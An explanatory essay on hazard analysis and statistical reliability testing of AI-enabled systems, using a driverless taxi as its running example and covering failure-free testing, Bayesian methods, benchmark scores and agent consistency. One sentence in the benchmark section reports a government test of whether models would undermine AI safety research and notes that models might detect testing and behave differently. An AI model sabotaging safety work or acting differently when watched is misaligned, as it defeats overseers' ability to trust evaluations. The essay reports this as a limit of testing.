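# Hazard Analysis and Statistical Reliability Testing of AI-Enabled Systems

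## What reliability testing and hazard analysis each ask

Statistical reliability testing and hazard analysis are two ways of judging whether a machine is fit for use near people. In reliability testing, engineers run the machine, or one of its parts, many times to estimate how often it fails. In hazard analysis, they study the machine's design and the people and organisations around it to work out how it could cause harm. Both practices developed alongside aircraft, missiles and power stations, and engineers now apply them to systems that contain artificial intelligence.

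A driverless taxi is an example of an AI-enabled system. The American company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. They carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that merges the signals into a picture of the objects nearby. Other software uses that picture to decide how to drive.

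Someone worried about such a car might ask how often this vision model makes errors, such as missing a cyclist. They can estimate this by testing the model on a large set of recordings labeled with the correct answers. They might also ask how the car could hurt someone, and for that question the recordings are of limited help. The model can miss a cyclist, but a passenger can also open a door into the cyclist's path while the model works perfectly, a mechanic can mount a camera a few degrees out of line, and the company can send out an update that makes the car brake later than its remote staff expect.

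### Terms

A *model* here is a program whose behaviour comes from data. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's answers roughly match a set of training examples. The taxi's vision model is one part of a *system*. In their handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. The analyst chooses where the system ends, and they advise including whatever the designers have some control over. For the taxi, that includes the brakes, the vision model, the mechanics, the remote staff and the managers who decide when to release new software. Pedestrians and the weather are outside the system.

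A *loss* is an outcome that the stakeholders have agreed to prevent, such as a death or, if they include it, a leaked recording of a passenger's journey. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, leads to a loss. The taxi is in a hazardous state when it travels too close to a person to stop in time, although usually the person stays on the kerb and no loss follows. Leveson and Thomas separate the two terms because designers can influence the taxi's distance from people but cannot stop people from stumbling into the road. They also warn against listing causes as hazards. "The vision model misses a pedestrian" is a possible cause, and analysts who start from it will tend to overlook causes involving the mechanic or the camera.

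*Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways the system could reach such a state and for requirements that would prevent it. For example, the taxi might be required to slow down whenever its sensors give conflicting readings about whether someone is in the road.

A *failure* occurs when a component or system does not perform its intended function. *Reliability* is the probability that it does what its specification requires, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Both terms depend on a requirement. If the taxi brakes too late to avoid the car in front, its brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop it in that distance (an example from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, 2012). *Safety* is the absence of losses. It is a property of the whole taxi service on the streets where it operates, so an unsafe system can contain reliable parts. The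 National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses a less strict definition, under which a system is safe once its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. This is closer to how regulators have to decide, since no taxi will ever have zero risk. Under either definition, safety cannot be measured for the vision model alone.

The last term is the *operational profile*, which is how often different inputs and conditions occur in real use. For the taxi, it includes the share of driving at night, in rain and past schools. Littlewood (2000) stresses in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a reliability figure always describes a product in a particular environment. Suppose the vision model misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 by night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses about 11 in 10,000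 overall. If half of them do, the same model misses about 50 in 10,000.

### Two traditions

Reliability became a technical idea just after the First World War. Engineers used it to compare aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by counting accidents per hour of flight (Høyland and Rausand, 1994, *A brief history of reliability*). The first reliability figure was therefore an accident rate for a whole system, and the habit of treating reliability and safety as the same thing dates from the start of the field.

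The attention to components came later, with more complicated machines. Høyland and Rausand relate that the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down early, although their makers had tried hard to get good parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser worked out why. If a machine works only when all its parts work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

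R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A missile with 1,000 parts, all of which must work and each of which is 99.9% reliable, works about 37% of the time. Designers can improve this by using better parts, fewer parts, or spare parts that take over when others fail.

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) recounts how reliability engineering became a profession in military electronics after the Second World War. Its practitioners duplicated components, built in safety margins and replaced parts on a schedule. They estimated failure rates through life testing, in which they ran a batch of specimens under real operating conditions, recorded when each one failed, and calculated a rate without examining how the specimens worked internally.

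They also needed a way to reason from a broken part to its effects. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which came out of American military work in the late 1940s, lists components, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. One line for the taxi might read: left camera, lens iced over, no view of the cycle lane. A fault tree works in the other direction. The analyst starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it, joined by AND and OR. A Boeing document on the method credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the idea, in 1962, and describes Boeing's use of it on the Minuteman nuclear missile. Analysts can also add probabilities to a fault tree. If the camera and the lidar each miss a person once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, both miss once in a million. But fog can impair both at once,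 in which case the misses aren't independent and the one-in-a-million figure is far too low.

The other tradition, system safety, grew out of the same missile programmes. Within 18 months of the Atlas F becoming operational, four of the 71 missiles had blown up in their silos. Leveson's white paper retells one of these accidents from an Air Force manual. The engineers had sized the counterweights of a silo's lift for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that in a test the missile would have to come back down still fuelled, and it dropped the last five feet.

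Each designer on these projects had been responsible for the safety of his own part, but many of the problems were in how the parts worked together. Until then the Air Force had mostly learned by flying, investigating crashes and fixing their causes, which was too expensive with missiles and unthinkable with warheads. The Air Force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and a standard for the whole Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882, followed in June 1969. Under this approach, engineers look for hazards while the design is still on paper. They rely mainly on qualitative judgement because there is no working system to test and little data at that stage.

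### Software

Software created difficulties for both traditions, especially reliability engineering, because it does not wear out. Hardware ages, breaks or is damaged by its surroundings. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a software fault is present from the first day. Littlewood, in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design" because its failures always result from design mistakes. The old remedies are therefore much less effective. Two identical pumps seldom seize in the same minute, but two copies of a program give the same wrong answer to the same input, and replacing the program with a fresh copy every 1,000 hours achieves nothing.

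Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of the probability that a program fails. Leveson and Thomas think the older methods break down here because they treat failures as random events, and software and people do not behave randomly. Littlewood thinks probabilities do apply to software. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will next turn up, so the failures users meet are uncertain and call for probabilities just as hardware failures do. Butler and Finelli partly agree with both positions. They write that software alone is simply correct or incorrect, but that it produces errors in a random pattern when it receives unpredictable inputs.

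Littlewood seems right about a program running in a known setting. His argument is less useful for estimating reliability in a setting where nobody has watched the program run. He concedes that testers cannot measure reliability in one environment and use the standard models to predict it for another.

Reliability engineers responded by adapting their statistics. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first software reliability model to 1967. Leveson instead changed the theory of accidents. Writing in *Safety Science*, Leveson (2004) argued that explaining accidents as chains of events works well for physical breakdowns in fairly simple systems but no longer suited newer systems. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people, software and organisations in charge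 did not keep the system within safe limits. STPA is the hazard analysis method built on that theory.

### What a learned component adds

Conventional software has a specification, or could have one. For example, a developer can specify that the brakes must engage within a tenth of a second of the command. But nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels so that the definition includes a man in a wheelchair and a child in a dinosaur costume but excludes a runner in an advertisement on the side of a bus. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, says that learned models have no meaningful functional specification and that their developers may be unable to say what a correct output would be.

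This matters for the statistics because a failure can only be defined against a requirement. Testers work around this by using labelled examples. People mark the pedestrians in a set of images, and each disagreement between the model and the marks counts as an error. The resulting error rate measures the model's performance on those images, judged by those marks. How well it predicts errors on the street next winter depends on how closely the images match the operational profile.

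The National Academies report that engineers cannot inspect a large neural network to find the gaps in what it has learned. Such a network is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, and present methods have trouble detecting those inputs. For images, even "unlike" is hard to define, because every photograph is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel. In one well-known demonstration, a change too slight for a person to see led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adds that uncertainty about an AI component's capabilities and the complexity of its outputs make hazard analysis harder.

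When the taxi company retrains the model on new examples, it changes numbers throughout the network, and behaviour can shift on inputs the retraining was not meant to affect. Even for conventional safety-critical programs, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the repair. Retraining usually changes much more than a repair does. Sending the cars to another city leaves the model unchanged but alters the operational profile, which can invalidate an old error rate just as thoroughly.

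The National Academies also point out that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the rules for critical subsystems can demand failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the 5% is per image and safety engineers normally count failures per hour. A car that misses a cyclist in one video frame may also detect her in the next. Still, no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

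In engineering, as Leveson and Thomas explain, control means anything that keeps a system within intended limits, such as an interlock, a maintenance procedure, a law or an incentive. An AI component "cannot be fully controlled" in this sense when its developers cannot state in advance what it should do for every input, cannot establish by examining it what it will do, and cannot rely on its behaviour staying the same after retraining or in a new setting. Large conventional programs have some of these problems too, but to a much lesser degree.

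The word "fully" matters here. The company cannot control how the vision model interprets the dinosaur costume, but it can cap the car's speed near a school, let a separate radar trigger the brakes, and keep the cars in the depot during a snowstorm. These measures limit the consequences of a mistake without requiring the model to be right.

### Component or system, statistical or analytic

People often speak as if testing were always about components and analysis always about systems. These are separate distinctions, and all four combinations exist.

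| | Statistical: estimate a rate from trials or use | Analytic: reason from the design |
|---|---|---|
| **Component** | Count the pedestrians that the vision model misses in 100,000 labelled images | Prove that no small change to a given image alters the model's answer |
| **Whole system** | Compare the taxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers | Search for the ways in which car, staff and company could together endanger someone |

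For the proof in the top right cell, the engineer takes an image *x*, a model *f*, a measure of distance *d* and a small number ε, and shows that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε. Each proof covers only one image *x* and the images near it, and the model's answer *f*(*x*) may be wrong.

Waymo uses methods from both cells of the bottom row. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, it cites a public comparison of its driverless crash rates with human benchmarks, and its *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) lists hazard analysis among the methods it applies from the beginning of development. Some methods fit more than one cell. FMEA starts with single components and traces the effects of their failures up to the system, and a fault tree with probabilities on its branches is a form of analysis whose numbers come from statistics.

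Much work on AI safety stays in the top row. *Safety* describes projects in industry, government and universities that discuss the robustness of models intensely, often leaving out wider safety questions. If nobody can fully specify or control the AI component, can any number of trials show that the system around it is safe? If not, what can engineers find by analysing the whole system that trials miss, and what should they do differently as a result?

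## How much failure-free testing can prove

The simplest evidence of reliability is a series of trials without a failure, which engineers call failure-free testing. Suppose the taxi company plays its vision model 3,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians and the model detects every pedestrian. The company can rule out a miss rate of one in 100, because a model with that rate would almost certainly have missed somebody. It cannot conclude that the model never misses anybody, because a model that misses one person in 10,000 would probably have passed too. Engineers can use a short formula to calculate which failure rates a test like this rules out.

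### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose how large a risk they will take of being fooled by a lucky run, usually 5%, and run enough trials that a model with failure probability *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

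Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001 this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 clean trials. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Conversely, after *n* clean trials, testers can rule out failure probabilities above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

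| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials if none fail, or about 4,740 if one fails.

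*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate *p* were above the bound *b*, a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean, as people often assume, that there is a 95% chance that *p* is below *b*. That chance depends on what the tester believed before testing. If the tester thought every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability that *p* is below *b* after *n* clean trials is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same as the confidence level. If the tester had good reasons to distrust the model, the probability could be much lower.

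### One in a billion

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning in 1993 to reliability targets for aircraft control, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. To distinguish such a system from one ten times worse, with error rates of a few per cent, testers should wait for about three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes just as long if no failures occur.

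Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long to show that a system meets the aircraft target. Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. They fitted a curve to the trend and assumed that it would continue. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the curve reaches after 23 bugs are fixed. The 23rd bug would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it alone would take 340,000 years.

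Littlewood explains that debugging slows down like this because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In a large set of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults, and together they can matter even though testers will never find most of them.

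### Redundant versions

Engineers make hardware more dependable by duplicating it, and some have tried the same with software. Several teams write the program separately, and a voting mechanism accepts the majority answer. Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million executions. The system fails only if at least two are wrong together, and if they fail independently the probability of that is

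3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

per execution, or about one in 100 million per hour at one execution a second. Testing each version to one in a million is laborious but possible, so this looks like a way round the problem. Butler and Finelli point out that the figure depends entirely on independence. Without it, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

Testing cannot establish that versions fail independently at these levels of reliability. In one of the paper's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together around once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years, would most likely see none, and might then declare the versions independent. The system would be hundreds of times less reliable than they thought. To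 rule this out, they would have to test for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

Where failures are common enough to count, the evidence is against versions of a program failing independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and the versions' failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent.

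Littlewood gives two reasons. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on 1% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each version then has a failure probability of 0.001, so independence would predict one joint failure in a million inputs. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.01², or one in 100,000. More generally, if a version fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*), two separately written versions fail together with probability

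E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is the variation in difficulty, which can only make the result worse. The same argument should apply to two vision models if fog makes both more likely to fail. Redundancy still helps somewhat, and Littlewood says experiments support this, but nobody can say how much it helps in a particular case.

Littlewood suggests a more promising design, in which a complicated main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the pair would fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. This calculation also needs an independence assumption, but a weaker one, that the main system is no more likely to fail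 if the backup is faulty. In the taxi, the backup could be a plain radar circuit that applies the brakes. A proof would show that the circuit meets its specification, but Littlewood warns that the specification itself may be wrong.

### What prior knowledge adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results.

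The gain is small if they begin with little knowledge. Littlewood reports a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993: a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another *t*₀. One way to derive it is to start with every failure rate λ equally likely. The clean record multiplies the weight on each rate by e^(−λ*t*₀), and after rescaling, the density is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is then

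∫ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. For a 99% chance of surviving the next year, the system would need 99 clean years behind it.

Airliners enter service with much less than that. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers an explanation. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, and testing before certification might supply 1,000. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with more aircraft, and so on. The argument relies on a strong prior from the design and verification work, because test flights alone would not justify even the first six months.

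The choice of prior is a weak point. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can defend a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, an assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is below some engineering goal ε, perhaps with a lower limit on how good the system could possibly be. Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. To claim that the failure probability is below *p*, a less demanding figure than ε, after *n* clean trials, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. Bayes' theorem then gives

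confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the vision model fails less than once in 10,000 trials and wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. She needs 830 failure-free trials instead of the 2,995 that the classical formula requires. If she is only 50% sure, she needs 3,270. The reduction depends on her already being confident of a stricter claim than the one she wants to prove. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, with the same 90% belief in a goal ten times stricter, she would still need more than 800 million failure-free trials.

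Zhao and colleagues think the prior belief could come from simulation or from verified safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, since nobody can yet prove the learned parts correct. They accept that some targets will stay out of reach.

Failures complicate the method further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can make two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed danger. The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is below about one in nine billion, and a long clean run raises that confidence to the required level. Then the monitor makes one error of a known kind. If the assessor has assumed a minimum only for the total failure probability, her worst-case confidence falls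 to zero and no amount of later success restores it. This is because her assumptions allow for the possibility that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of error, so the error could be proof that the monitor is bad. If she can justify a minimum for each kind of error separately, a finite clean run is enough to restore her confidence. If the log records a failure but not its kind, the result can be more favourable than the full facts would justify. Salako and Muhammad warn that this can mislead even an assessor who is trying to be cautious.

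### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, treated each mile that a driverless car travels as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, a distance of the same order as Waymo's total so far. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years.

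This test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and only one such fleet in 20 would have none. Even cars ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

The required test distance is longer once deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96). At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars.

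Testing for less severe events takes much less driving. At the rates for human drivers, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash would be enough, which the 100 cars could drive in two months and one month respectively. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes may be the better measure, because seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from being fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison holds only if the driverless cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often.

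### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that tests are independent and equally likely to fail, like repeated tosses of the same coin. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) is written for engineers who want to put their software's operating hours into the formula and report the result. It says this generally won't work because real software seldom meets the formula's conditions.

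The trials have to come from the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the test record. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the normal function stops working. The supplier's records don't include that combination because ordinary users never enter it. If it occasionally occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will fail there despite its excellent record.

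For most purposes, test conditions don't have to be identical to those in real use. If the conditions missing from the tests make up a share *s* of real use, they can add at most *s* to the failure probability. Suppose the taxi's vision model passes 3,000 trials without snow, and snow accounts for 1% of its driving. The testers can then rule out a failure probability above about 1.1%, instead of 0.1%. A gap of one in a million would hardly affect a target of one in 1,000, but it would be too large to support a claim of one in a billion. It is hard to know which conditions are missing, however. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS, but which soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

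The trials also have to be independent. A hundred thousand video frames from 100 drives amount to fewer than 100,000 independent trials, because a model that misses a cyclist in one frame will often miss her in the next. If failures cluster completely by drive, the testers have only 100 trials and can rule out failure rates above about 3% of drives, rather than above about three in 100,000 frames. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another.

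Software that remembers earlier inputs raises a similar problem. Ladkin and Littlewood count each use of a program as one trial if the program then returns to a fixed starting state, as many protection systems in nuclear power stations do. For an operating system that runs for months, the whole period between switching it on and switching it off is one trial. By the same reasoning, each conversation with a chatbot that starts afresh every time could count as a trial, but each task done by an AI agent that keeps notes from task to task could not.

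Finally, the testers or their tools have to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record of *n* trials rules out rates above 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, the record gives no information about it, however long it is. Even a perfect log of a driverless car's behaviour may not show whether a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad point out that when the monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their simulation.

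### Why an update weakens old evidence

The system must also stay the same throughout testing, and developers keep changing AI models. Littlewood treats a repaired program as new because there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make it. Earlier successful repairs give some reassurance, but they do not show that the latest one introduced no new fault, and the same is true of retraining.

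If a company follows the rule strictly and runs *m* trials between updates, it can never rule out failure rates below about 3/*m* for the current version, even after ten years of testing. With a million trials a month and monthly updates, it can never show that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, particularly after a small change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much of it still counts. In the paper's example, the car stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is below one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and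 14% of winter driving. With these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Adding more winter driving helps less and less, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

The exchange rate of roughly eight to one is specific to that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for future work. It should be harder to justify 90% confidence that a retrained model is no worse than the old one, because weather records can support the claim about summer, but there is no comparably simple evidence about a network's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues mention one case in which old mileage might remain useful evidence. If a separate safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays unchanged, the whole car's failure rate may remain nearly constant while the learned parts change. That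 assumption is still approximate, because a new model can make new kinds of mistake that the subsystem was not designed to catch.

### Where testing is enough

Statistical testing remains possible for modest targets. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England uses software to shut down the reactor when necessary. According to Littlewood, this software underwent a test of about 46,000 demands, the number it would have to handle without failure to give 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands. That test came after the licensing decision. Earlier tests did not represent real demands, so experts judged the evidence as a whole and agreed that it supported only one in 1,000, although the original requirement was one in 10,000. Engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was good enough, so the evidence for the software was sufficient.

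Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that even a rough figure is useful. He imagines a software component whose mechanical backup fails at a rate of 10⁻², and a separate part that fails at 10⁻⁵. Engineers who assume an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, will spend their effort on the separate part. But if the software's true rate is 10⁻², it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and they should get attention first. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to show this. This standard is looser than Ladkin and Littlewood's. It seems reasonable for deciding what to improve, but is less suitable for deciding whether to put the system into service.

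Ashmore's laboratory ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could try every possible input to a small control program within a day. Images can't be tested exhaustively in this way, because even a ten-by-ten-pixel grey image with 256 shades has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions.

Speed matters because Butler and Finelli's conclusion has an exception, which they found themselves. If a system receives *K* inputs per unit of time in real use, and each takes time *R* to test, the expected test time for a failure probability *P* on a mission of length *t* is *RKt*/*P*. Rarely used systems therefore need less test time. The table gives their figures for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

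| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

These figures are again the expected time to a first failure, and a failure-free test that gives 95% confidence takes three times as long. Butler and Finelli consider the figures optimistic because slow systems usually need more time for each input and somebody has to check the answers.

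AI models seem well placed to use this exception because a company can run thousands of identical copies at once. A system that receives one input a day would have to pass about 1.25 billion tests without a failure. With 1,000 copies and a tenth of a second per test, that would take about a day and a half, so computing time would no longer be the obstacle.

Even with extra copies of the model, testers still need to collect 1.25 billion independent inputs that match real use and check the model's answer to each one. For a vision model that handles ten frames a second, the same target would take more than three million years of recorded driving. Checking is also slow. A person who spends ten seconds on each image would need over four working years to check the three million images required for a one-in-a-million bound. In Ashmore's tests, the software alone could run about a million cases a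 second, but checking the answers cut that to 320. A second AI model could do the checking, but if it tends to fail on the same images, it may approve the first model's mistakes.

Driving is also harder to test because the car's actions change what its sensors detect next. Recordings cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. A simulator can, but its results depend on how accurately it models real driving.

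The exception should hold for tasks where each request stands alone and an ordinary program can check the answer, such as writing school timetables. Real timetable requests are fairly easy to collect, and a simple program can look for clashes, so testers could probably establish a low failure rate within days. They could also build the checker into the product to reject bad timetables before anyone uses them, and the model's own failure rate would then matter much less.

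Even there, the result covers only what the checker tests. Ashmore's argument excludes mistaken requirements and the interaction between software and people. If the checker's rules omit the fact that the chemistry teacher spends Tuesdays at another school, the model can produce a million timetables that pass and still leave a class without a teacher.

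## What laboratory tests of AI components measure

Few AI models complete a long test without a failure, so developers usually report a score, the percentage of labelled cases that the model gets right. This is called model-centred evaluation because it measures the model's outputs separately from the people and machinery around it. A *benchmark* is a set of cases that many developers use to compare their models.

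### From test set to score

A score estimates how often the vision model errs on the road only if the test cases match the operational profile, as 1,000 moments picked at random from recent driving would. If engineers instead pick 1,000 hard moments, with rain, glare or wheelchairs, the score will be lower but they will find more faults. Benchmark designers often choose hard cases because a test that every model passes cannot be used to rank the models.

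A score also has a margin of error, because another sample of cases would have given a different result. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent cases right, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a system gets 80% of test cases correct, the margin of error is 15 percentage points either way with 26 cases, 6 points with 165, and 1 point with about 6,100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used test sets of 26 and 165 tasks to study AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. The smaller set, from a benchmark called τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk. It originally had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24, including wrong answers in the answer key.

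The margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of cases, but not for a faulty answer key or an arbitrary detail of the test. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a New Lines Institute report, collects examples of such details. Su and colleagues varied the single character that separated the example questions in a prompt. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark differed by 45.6% between the best and worst characters. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same small models on five sets of graphics processors and found that their mathematics scores varied by up to 8%. Newer models are somewhat more consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents still do worse when testers reword an instruction without changing its meaning.

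People often use a good test result to support a stronger claim than it justifies. The table lists four claims in order of strength.

| Claim | What testers need to support it |
|---|---|
| We saw no failure | A record of the trials, however few |
| The model passed | A result above a threshold that they fixed beforehand |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 uses | About 3,000 independent clean trials that match real use, on the same version of the model |
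| It cannot fail in this way | A proof, or a safeguard that makes the failure impossible |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Otherwise testers can look at the results first and pick a threshold that the model happens to meet.

No number of trials can show that an AI component will never fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would undermine research on AI safety. Some newer models did better than older ones, but the institute wrote that it could not conclude they would never undermine such work, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and the models might have detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

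### The same task more than once

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. This is partly because language models deliberately use randomness in choosing words, but results still vary when that randomness is turned off. The order in which processors add numbers depends on how busy they are, and a different order can round the result slightly differently. That tiny difference can change one word, after which the agent may take a different course.

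An agent with high average accuracy can still be unlikely to succeed several times in a row. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). It would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs to raise that chance to 90%.

Suppose two agents average 90% on a large set of office tasks. Agent A always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If each agent does eight different tasks picked at random, each has a 43% chance of succeeding at all eight. But if each agent does every task eight times, A succeeds all eight times on 90% of the tasks and B on 43%. A manager could find the tasks that A gets wrong and give them to a person. B could fail at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work.

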